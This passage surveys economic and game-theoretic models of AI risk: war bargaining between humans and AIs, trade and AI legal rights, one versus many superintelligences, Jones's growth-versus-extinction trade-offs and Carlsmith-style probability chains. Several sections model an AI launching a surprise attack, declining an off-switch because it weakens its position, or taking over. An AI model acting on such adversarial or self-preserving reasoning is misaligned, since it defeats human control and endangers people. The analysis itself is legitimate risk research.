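Two sides that are equally unsure might both put their chance of victory at 50%, so uncertainty alone does not show that they would go to war. Goldstein recognises this and looks for reasons their estimates would differ. Humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence in different ways. People who believe that an AI can never be more than an obedient tool may put their own chance of victory at 100%. Either side may also bluff, and a bluff is more likely to succeed when the other side knows so little.

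The deal disappears when the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds the humans' estimate of them by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys 20% of the pot, this threshold is 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, it is 100 points, so no disagreement is large enough. Even a side that is certain to win then expects only half the pot, and a deal can always give each side half. Anyone who expects a war to be ruinous for both sides therefore has little reason to expect overconfidence to start one. However, this holds only if the loss matters to both sides, and an AI that cares nothing for cities or farmland may see little loss in a war that people regard as ruinous.

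### Deals that cannot last

The other assumption is that both sides keep to the deal. Goldstein's main worry here is a power shift, meaning a change over time in each side's chance of winning. If AI systems keep improving, a settlement that reflects today's balance of power will not satisfy them later. People who foresee this may prefer to fight while they are still likely to win.

An example with two rounds of bargaining shows how this works. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing one pot today and another tomorrow, each worth 1. A war today decides who gets both pots and destroys a fifth of each. If the AI has a 10% chance of winning today, humans can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 from attacking now. If they wait and the AI's chance rises to 90%, it will demand at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of tomorrow's pot, which leaves at most 0.28 for humans. Even if the AI gives up all of today's pot, humans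 get no more than 1.28 by waiting, so they attack.

Both sides would be better off if the AI could bind itself to leave humans with, say, 1.5 of the two pots. The AI would keep 0.5, which is more than the 0.16 that war today is worth to it. But tomorrow the AI would be strong enough to break the promise and would gain by doing so, so the two sides fight even though they agree about every probability.

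The result depends on the size of the shift. If the AI's chance rises from 10% to only 50%, humans can get up to 1.6 by waiting, and a deal is possible again. The limit in this example is 70%. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often reach a deal when a shift is gradual, so the danger comes from sudden shifts. He expects sudden shifts because AI systems sometimes acquire abilities abruptly as developers train them with more computing power, and because AI systems may come to improve themselves. An optimist and a pessimist can now both accept the model and disagree only about how far an AI's military strength could rise before humans and the AI can renegotiate.

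Some deals themselves also shift power. If an AI agrees to an off-switch, it immediately becomes weaker and can no longer defend the rest of the agreement. If people let an AI improve itself a little, they likewise become a little weaker. A compromise between the two positions still causes a smaller shift.

Goldstein adds a third problem, which concerns how bad a war would become. In his illustrative game, each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best by matching the other, so it should choose total war if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that human enemies keep wars limited with focal points, conspicuous boundaries that each expects the other to respect, such as a coastline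 or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Many of these boundaries depend on symmetry between the two sides, but an AI may have no civilians to spare in return for sparing human ones, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

This is a reason to expect that a war would be worse, but it does not support the claim that there will be one. It may even count against that claim, because when both sides expect a war to be more destructive, there are more deals that both would prefer to fighting. The effects of Goldstein's three causes of war therefore cannot simply be added together.

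### What trade changes

So far in this sequence, humans and AIs have only divided resources that already exist. Critics of the prisoner's dilemma can object that the two could also create something by working together. Salib and Goldstein base their proposal on this possibility. They would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can.

They suggest that humans and AIs could make small contracts that a court can enforce, such as computing time in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange leaves both sides slightly better off, and an attack would end all future exchanges. They do not suggest a contract not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it.

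Suppose that trade adds some amount to each side's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that neither attacks. Peace is then worth 3,000 plus the gains from trade, and a surprise attack is still worth 5,000. If the gains exceed 2,000, the AI and humans each do best to remain peaceful when they expect the other side to do so.

Whether the gains are that large depends on how long both sides expect to keep trading. Suppose, again for illustration, that each round of trade is worth 500 to each side. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, the expected total is 500/(1 − 0.9) = 5,000, which is more than enough. If the chance is below 75%, the total is too small and both sides go back to attacking. At 70%, for example, it is about 1,667.

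Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. If trade is worth 5,000 to each side, attacking first makes sense only for a side that thinks the other is more than 75% likely to attack. If trade is worth 2,100, barely enough to make peace worthwhile, that threshold falls to just over 9%, and peace is too fragile to rely on. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains to be astronomical. If they are right, a side would have to be almost certain that the other will attack before attacking made sense. With gains of 100,000, for example, the threshold is about 99%.

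An obvious objection is that people may have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI's time may become so valuable that it gains by leaving less valuable tasks to people. This is correct, but it shows only that the gains from trade are above zero, and in the game above they have to exceed 2,000. An AI could benefit from hiring people but benefit more from taking their land and power stations.

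Adding the power shift back to the model makes the problem harder. Suppose that trade with people is worth 5,000 to the AI today but will be worth only 1,000 once the AI can do nearly everything more cheaply itself. Peace will then be worth 4,000 to it, less than a surprise attack. People who foresee this are again the declining power, with a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein argue that the danger of AIs using their rights to build up power is smaller than it seems. But they claim only that trade will remain possible for much longer than many people expect. The strength of their case therefore depends on whether some better guarantee of peace arrives before useful trade ends.

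### Objections from readers

When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on a forum, readers took the critic's role in the third step and named factors he had left out. One doubted that humans and AIs would each form a unified side. Goldstein answered that he discusses the question in the paper without resolving it, and that his argument requires only that one AI, or a group acting together, become powerful enough to compete with human states.

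Another reader objected that the model assumes an AI that people can negotiate with. People can't negotiate with an asteroid, and bargaining with humans seems a small part of how ants might survive. Goldstein would agree about the ants, because he limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power. In the bargaining model, a war does less damage to the stronger side as the gap in power grows, and when *d* reaches zero, there is no room for a deal. But he describes human-level power as a wide range in the middle of possible AI capabilities, and a third reader rejected this description. If AI passes through the range in a few months, the model covers only that short period, and peace during it might not be worth much.

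The third reader also wanted someone to build an integrated model that would extend the reasoning to every assumption at once. He imagined a diagram of 8,192 paths that AI development could take, all but three of which lead to extinction or something close to it, though these numbers were guesses. The request is natural after a sequence like this one, in which power shifts undermine trade and the destructiveness of war determines whether overconfidence matters.

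### One superintelligent system or many?

A shorter dispute, over whether humanity would be safer with one superintelligent AI system or with many, shows how much a sequence can depend on a single number. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) take up the question in *AI Survival Stories* while replying to critics of their earlier work on "survival stories", the ways humanity might survive powerful AI.

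The sequence begins with a very simple model, in which a superintelligent system has some chance of being aligned with human goals. If there is only one system, humanity survives only if that system is aligned. If there are many, that chance becomes the proportion that are aligned. If the systems bargain with one another, the aligned ones get roughly that proportion of the available resources, and humanity survives on their share.

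With an illustrative 50% chance of alignment, one system gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving with all the resources and a 50% chance of extinction. Many systems give it near-certain survival with about half the resources. The average amount of resources is the same, but most people would prefer a secure half to a 50% chance of everything. An earlier draft of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The Polarity Problem* used a 10% chance of alignment and also tentatively ranked many systems above one.

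Cappelen and colleagues then name three complications. The first is that the systems may fight instead of bargaining. Suppose the probability of conflict is 80% and humans have a 20% chance of surviving it. Their overall chance of survival with many systems is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. With a single system it is 50%, so the single system is now safer.

The reversal depends on the chance of alignment as well as on the conflict. If that chance is 10%, as in the earlier draft, a single system gives only a 10% chance of survival, and the 36% chance with many systems is much better. Pessimists about alignment therefore have more reason than optimists to prefer many systems, even if they expect those systems to fight. However, the chance of surviving a conflict probably depends on the chance of alignment. If only one system in ten is on humanity's side, people might survive a conflict less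 often than one time in five.

The second complication is that misaligned systems could easily destroy humanity even when aligned ones exist. The simple model needs a large population so that the aligned share is predictable, but a larger population also contains more systems that might attack. If there are ten misaligned systems and each has an independent 7% chance of wiping out humanity, humanity's chance of survival is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. This is already slightly worse than relying on a single system with a 50% chance of being aligned.

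The third is an "alignment tax", a loss of capability that developers accept to make a system aligned. If aligned systems make up half the population but each has only half the bargaining power of an unaligned one, their share of resources falls from a half to a third. Humanity's chance of survival does not change, so the ranking stays the same for anyone who cares only about survival. It may reverse for someone who cares about how many resources humanity ends up with. The first step of the procedure should have settled whether the claim was about survival or resources.

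Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to say which outcome is better for humanity. This is fair, but all three of their complications count against having many systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had suggested an advantage of having many, which is that humans might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do, even if most of the systems were misaligned. Dividing the population into aligned and misaligned systems also assumes that each system's alignment is largely independent of the others'. If developers train them all with the same method, they may all turn out aligned or all misaligned, and having many would then be no safer than having one.

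### How a sequence can mislead

An analyst can often get the conclusion they want by choosing the order of the models. Suppose two analysts agree to stop at the first new model that leaves the verdict unchanged. The first goes from the prisoner's dilemma (conflict) to the bargaining model (peace), then to disagreement about who would win (conflict) and power shifts (conflict), and stops. The second goes from the prisoner's dilemma (conflict) to trade (peace) and the bargaining model (peace), and stops. Both followed the rule and used reasonable models, but they reached opposite conclusions.

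Letting the critic choose each new factor makes this harder to do deliberately. Going through the factors again in a different order is also worthwhile. If the final verdict changes, either the stopping rule was too lax or the factors interact and the analyst has to put the interacting ones into the same model. Neither analyst could have stopped where they did under the stricter rule suggested earlier, which requires two unchanged verdicts in a row.

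Without a stopping rule, people tend to stop when they like the answer. An advocate of many superintelligent systems could stop at the secure half share and an opponent at 36%, and neither would have said anything false. Readers of a published sequence usually can't tell whether this happened, because papers report the models their authors kept and seldom the order in which they tried them.

A less obvious mistake is to keep using a result after dropping the assumption that produced it. A result from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein is easy to misuse in this way. Their main model is about whether the first AGI will defeat all later ones. The first AGI succeeds if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the second AGI's lag behind it plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. For example, if the first needs 30 days to prepare its attack, a rival that is 15 days behind and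 needs 3 days to prepare its defence will be ready in time. The comparison does not include takeoff time, which is the time an AGI needs to develop to the point where it can attack or defend.

Takeoff time cancels out in this model only because it is the same for both AGIs, so the result does not show that the speed of takeoff has no effect on how many survive. If the second AGI takes 20 days longer to develop, its defence is ready after 38 days, and the attack succeeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list their assumptions and relax several of them in later sections, which makes the dependence on equal takeoff times easy to find.

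Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma model of conflict, threats of punishment don't work because the AI has nothing to lose. Once it can own property and make contracts, it has something to lose, so Salib and Goldstein argue that fines and other penalties could deter it. Someone who accepted their case for AI rights but still claimed that the law cannot deter an AI would be combining results from two incompatible models. The simplest way to guard against this mistake is to record each model's assumptions along with its verdict, as the fifth step requires.

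### Whether structured exchange settles disagreements

Nobody appears to have tested whether a modelling dialogue of this kind brings people who disagree about AI risk closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a related exercise, an adversarial collaboration in which people with opposing views on AI risk worked together to find out why they disagreed. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) report in *Why They Disagree* that it took months of structured interaction among small groups of experts and produced little convergence. The participants did learn that their disagreement was mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about moral values.

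Koçak and colleagues reached the same conclusion without bringing anyone together. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme that has featured many AI researchers, and used several language models to break each guest's arguments into chains of premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. The language models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and looked for where the two chains contradicted each other.

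The study concentrates on what it calls roots, the contradictions that would remain even if the speakers settled any other one. Causal claims accounted for 40% of the roots, forecasts for 26%, current facts for 19% and value judgements for 11%, though current facts made up about 39% of the premises. The speakers therefore mostly disagreed about how AI would develop and what it would lead to, both of which a model of catastrophic risk represents.

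These figures warrant caution. Podcast guests are not answering one another, and in a real exchange some of the contradictions might disappear while others emerged. Language models also did the sorting and comparing. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196, but they were checking the extraction, which is easier than deciding where two arguments diverge. The agreement with the adversarial collaboration is reassuring, because participants there could question one another and had more opportunity to bring out unstated values.

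About three-quarters of the conclusions in the podcasts rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and speakers left almost a third of their causal claims unstated. Listeners can easily miss such claims. A modelling dialogue might help, because someone who builds a model has to write down its causal claims before calculating anything, so a critic can see and dispute them.

Finding the point of disagreement is far from resolving it. Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The first question is close to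 the one that determines whether a power shift leads to war in Goldstein's model. Koçak and colleagues suggest that new evidence can gradually settle disagreements about forecasts and that research can narrow disputes about causes. People can revise their views as they see how quickly AI improves. Learning whether people could recover from a catastrophe will be much harder, because the most direct evidence would come only after one had happened.

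## A sequence worked through with numbers: economic growth against extinction risk

People who agree on how AI will develop can still disagree about how much danger its benefits are worth. In November 2023, a few months after Cowen complained that nobody had modelled AI risk, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth (*The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones 2023). He answers with a short sequence of simple models, and a later paper adds the question of how much to spend on reducing the risk. He calls his first risk figures "completely made up" and chose a high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, so all the results here are illustrative.

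### How long to run the AI

Suppose a society can run an advanced AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, rising from *c*₀ today to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*). Each year of use also brings a risk δ that everyone dies, so the chance of surviving all *T* years is e^(−δ*T*). When the society switches the AI off, the growth and the danger both stop, and the survivors consume *c* forever. Jones simplifies further by assuming that all the growth and danger come at once.

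Let *u*(*c*) be the utility of a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. If there are *N* people and the society discounts the future at a rate ρ, expected welfare is

e^(−δ*T*) × (*N*/ρ) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

*N* and ρ multiply everything, so they don't affect the best choice of *T*. Running the AI a little longer costs δ × *u*(*c*), because everyone might die. It gains *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The society should stop when the two are equal, which is when

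*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ.

The left side, which Jones calls *v*(*c*), is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Standard estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. If *g* is 10% and δ is 1%, the right side is 10. The society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

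If δ is 2%, the right side is only 5. Life is already too valuable to risk, so the society should never switch the AI on. The break-even point is an annual risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

### The curvature of utility

How long *v* takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula,

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

which becomes *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1. The parameter γ, called relative risk aversion, sets the curvature of utility. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones sets *c*₀ to 1 and chooses the constant *ū* to make *v* equal to 6 today.

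With logarithmic utility, *v* = 6 + log *c*, so log *c* has to reach 4. Consumption must therefore grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the best choice in this model carries about a one-in-three risk of extinction.

With γ = 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. Reaching that level takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the society stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

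The answers differ so much because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ = 2 it cannot exceed 7, and an average American is already at 6, so even unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to the value of being alive. No combination of growth rate and annual risk justifies a total extinction risk above about 5.4% in this version of the model. Logarithmic utility has no limit, and strangely, a lower annual risk then justifies a higher total risk. If the annual risk is only 0.5%, for example, the society should run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction.

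The curvature γ does not affect whether to start using the AI, because Jones sets *v* to 6 today in every case. For any γ, the AI should not be used if the annual risk is above 1.7%.

One objection is that the economy would grow even without AI. A forum post written for effective altruists, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds 2% annual growth whenever the AI is off and lets the danger build up over time instead of arriving at once. With near-logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. Under some of the post's other assumptions, the society never switches the AI on.

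### Unlimited growth and longer lives

Another objection is that 10% growth may be a poor summary of what AI could offer. Jones's next model allows for a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, and for medical progress that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy to 200. The society now makes a single choice. It can adopt the AI permanently and face a one-off risk of extinction, or do without it and grow at 2% a year. The largest risk worth taking is

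1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if everyone survives).

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, so if living standards would otherwise stay the same, it would justify an extinction risk of up to one-seventh. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which lowers the acceptable risk to one-fourteenth, or 7.1%. When γ is 1 or lower, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

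*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds the same dividing line in a wider set of scenarios that includes AI takeover. A planner with realistic risk aversion is cautious, and only unbounded utility can overturn that result.

Longer lives change the answer because they have no such upper limit. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both affect how long people live. With γ = 2, his formula gives an acceptable risk of about 26% even if AI only halves mortality and does nothing for growth. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a similar case by comparing the decision to an operation that might kill the patient immediately but would add many years of better health if it succeeded.

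These figures depend on a view about population as well as medicine. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so the population grows faster when people live longer, and his welfare measure counts every additional person. In his alternative example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify even more risk, up to a 50% chance of extinction. Someone who doesn't think a larger population makes the world better would need a different model.

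A lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too.

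### How much to spend on safety

The first paper treats the risk as fixed, and Jones lists safety investment among the things it leaves out. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will build the AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He first compares the problem to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

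In the model, a society spends a share *x* of its income on safety each year for ten years, and then faces a single extinction risk of

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. The society should spend until the last dollar is worth as much in lives saved as in consumption. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and one full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Spending so much to remove a third of a percentage point makes sense only because each life has such a high value in the model.

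Changing one input at a time gives recommended spending between 5.9% and 29.5% of GDP. The lowest figure comes from assuming that money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and the highest from adding one future generation as large as the present one. Doubling the initial risk gives 23.2%. Making spending more effective can raise or lower the recommended amount. If a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, the society should spend 7.2%. At 50% it should spend 15.8%, but at 80% only 12.5%, because a smaller sum then removes most of the removable risk.

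Spending nothing can also be the best choice. This happens when the product of the risk, the share of it that money can remove, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life is too small, so a low value for any one of them can be enough. With the other values at baseline, the society should spend nothing if the risk is below about 0.24%.

Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10 million draws, taking the initial risk from between 0% and 2% and using similarly wide ranges for most of the other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. When he raised the maximum initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose. His main results place no value on future people, so the case for spending something does not depend on concern for distant generations. In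 *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

The weakest input is probably the assumed risk reduction per dollar. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked what Jones had assumed about it, and pointed out that many people working on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. In Jones's formula, spending can fail to reduce risk but cannot increase it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes the productivity of safety research the central unknown in a model of how to pace AI development, and notes that nobody has measured how much danger such research removes.

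### What a larger model might hide

Jones's simulation varies five inputs but keeps γ at 2, although γ made the difference between accepting a 4% and a 33% risk of extinction in the first paper. The spending equation gives about 18% of GDP with γ = 1, 15.8% with γ = 2, and about 14% with γ = 3. γ matters little here because the second model takes the value of life directly from government figures, and safety spending changes consumption by about a fifth, compared with a factor of 55 in the first model.

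Curvature (γ) therefore largely determines how much risk to accept for growth, but hardly affects how much to spend on safety. Separate models make this easy to see. In an integrated model of growth, mortality and safety spending, γ would be one of many inputs, and a user might draw it from a range and report the average result. If γ were equally likely to be 1 or 2, the average acceptable risk in Jones's first example would be about 19%, which is far too high if γ is 2 and far too low if it is 1. A sensitivity analysis could reveal the problem, but only if the user varied γ separately for each question.

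Once a model makes curvature explicit, people can argue about its value. Economist Danial Lashkari does so in his comments on the second paper, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, using evidence on how the value people place on their lives rises with income. With γ = 2, someone who becomes twice as rich should value their life more than four times as highly. The studies he cites suggest that this value would at most double, which implies that γ is between about 0.3 and 0.8. Utility would then have no upper limit. In Jones's first model, with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, it would be optimal never to switch the AI off, although extinction would eventually be almost certain.

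Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a reason to doubt that one formula can describe both ordinary pay rises and a fiftyfold increase in wealth. The evidence is still a problem for anyone who relies on Jones's cautious results, because it comes from the same kind of research on the value of life that he uses to set *v*.

The upper limit itself is also uncertain, because new products may raise it. The forum extension cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that unlimited wealth buys a better life today than it could have a thousand years ago, because people have invented so much since. If AI doubled the limit, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to about 54%. The cautious results therefore hold only if AI provides more of what money can already buy and little that is new.

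### What Jones takes as given

All these models take the probability of extinction as an input, and none of them helps to estimate it. With logarithmic utility, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% cuts the recommended period of use from 40 years to zero, and expert estimates vary by far more than a factor of two. Lashkari suggests that a society might be averse to ambiguity, judging each option by the least favourable probability it considers plausible. If it thought the annual risk was between 1% and 2%, it would assume 2% and never start, whereas a society that assumed the midpoint, 1.5%, would start.

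Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looked at what governments pay to prevent a comparable disaster. She estimated that the United States spent about $3 billion to halve the risk of a devastating asteroid strike, which implies that it valued each American life at about $0.75 million. Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million. She accepts that his calculation may be right about what society should spend, but his figures look very optimistic as a prediction of what it will spend.

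Other critics think Jones undervalues the future. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that the first paper ignores digital minds and the vast future that extinction would destroy, and so makes gambling look far too attractive. This objection holds if a slower and safer route would also lead to those lives, because extinction would then be a greater loss than Jones allows. But if taking the risk is the only way they could exist, they count as a benefit of AI, and the extension shows that population growth during AI use cancels extinction risk one for one.

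His models don't include a slower route. In the first paper, society chooses how much AI to use at a fixed level of danger, while in the second it chooses how much to spend on safety for an AI that is coming anyway. Lashkari doubts that people can separate the two decisions, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Suppose that γ is 2 and an AI would bring 10% growth. The highest one-off risk worth accepting is then 4.9%, so the AI is too dangerous to adopt if its risk is 6%. If cheap safety work could reduce the risk to 4%, society should do the work and then adopt the AI, but neither paper includes that option.

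Gan's model does include delay. A developer divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable AI and doing safety research. In a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If safety research is productive enough, doing it first reduces this chance to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Jones had anticipated this objection, writing that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling before applying calculations like his.

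The models also assume a single planner who decides for everyone. People with different incomes would choose differently, because a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to a poorer person. With γ = 2, a country with half the average American's consumption would start using the AI if the annual risk were below 4%, while the United States would do so only below 1.7%. If either country went ahead, both would face the danger. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs building AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

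Developers also compete, so they may go ahead even when they would all prefer to stop. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding competitors increases speed and reduces safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Jones's result that a society should stop after four and a half years therefore does not mean that anyone would stop. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones described the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma and suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. Chevalier expects the same difficulty between countries. Some may rely on safety research that others pay for, and if the United States restrains its own developers, other countries may take more risks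 to get ahead.

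## Combining separate steps into one probability

Jones's models need a probability of extinction as an input, and someone has to supply it. A common method is to break the catastrophe into steps and multiply their conditional probabilities, as along one path of an event tree. The chain rule of probability justifies this. For three events,

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*).

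The rule holds for any number of events, whether or not they influence one another, but each probability after the first must be conditional on all the earlier events. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and an umpire cancels a match if and only if it rains. The chance of both rain and a cancelled match is 50% × 100% = 50%. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities, 50% and 50%, wrongly gives 25%.

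### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses the chain rule to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from power over people. The last column of the table shows the running product of his figures.

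| By 2070 | Probability, given the lines above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
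| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's probability for the fourth premise is conditional on the earlier ones. By this point he has assumed that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that the incentives to build are strong. Under those assumptions, he gives serious failures a 65% chance. Without them, such failures might seem unlikely, because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. His estimate isn't higher partly because he expects smaller accidents to warn people first.

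Carlsmith does not put much weight on the total. He reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he has in mind, and that low and high values for the premises give results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small increases in the premises would be enough to double the total. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, an increase of at most 12 percentage points each, would bring the total to just over 10%.

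### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end and list four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
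- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare the situation to four tosses of biased coins. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives and the tossing stops. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four probabilities of tails, each conditional on the earlier coins having landed tails. "Destruction" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. The probability is for a period of a few thousand years.

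The paper illustrates the method with invented characters. Each figure below is the chance that a survival story succeeds if all the stories to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
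| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The totals are correct, although the paper's caption mistakenly says to multiply the chances of success. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but the paper gives this as the ratio between their chances of survival, which differ by a factor of less than three. For a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, the paper puts the probability of destruction at between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

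The stories can overlap, since humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway. Cappelen and colleagues use the example of a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue to explain why this overlap doesn't make the calculation wrong. Both companies might send a boat, but the castaway's chance of rescue depends only on the probability that the first sends one and the probability that the second does if the first does not.

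Cappelen and colleagues argue that every story faces serious difficulties. A ban, for example, would require worldwide agreement among competitors who each want the benefits of AI. They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk of destruction at or below 5%, they must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. Cappelen and colleagues call this a strong attitude, but the moderate optimist already holds it, since two protections with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance that at least one works. The argument therefore depends mainly on the case against the plateaus.

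### When the steps share a cause

The most serious mistake in combining steps is to multiply unconditional probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps and an expert gives each a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

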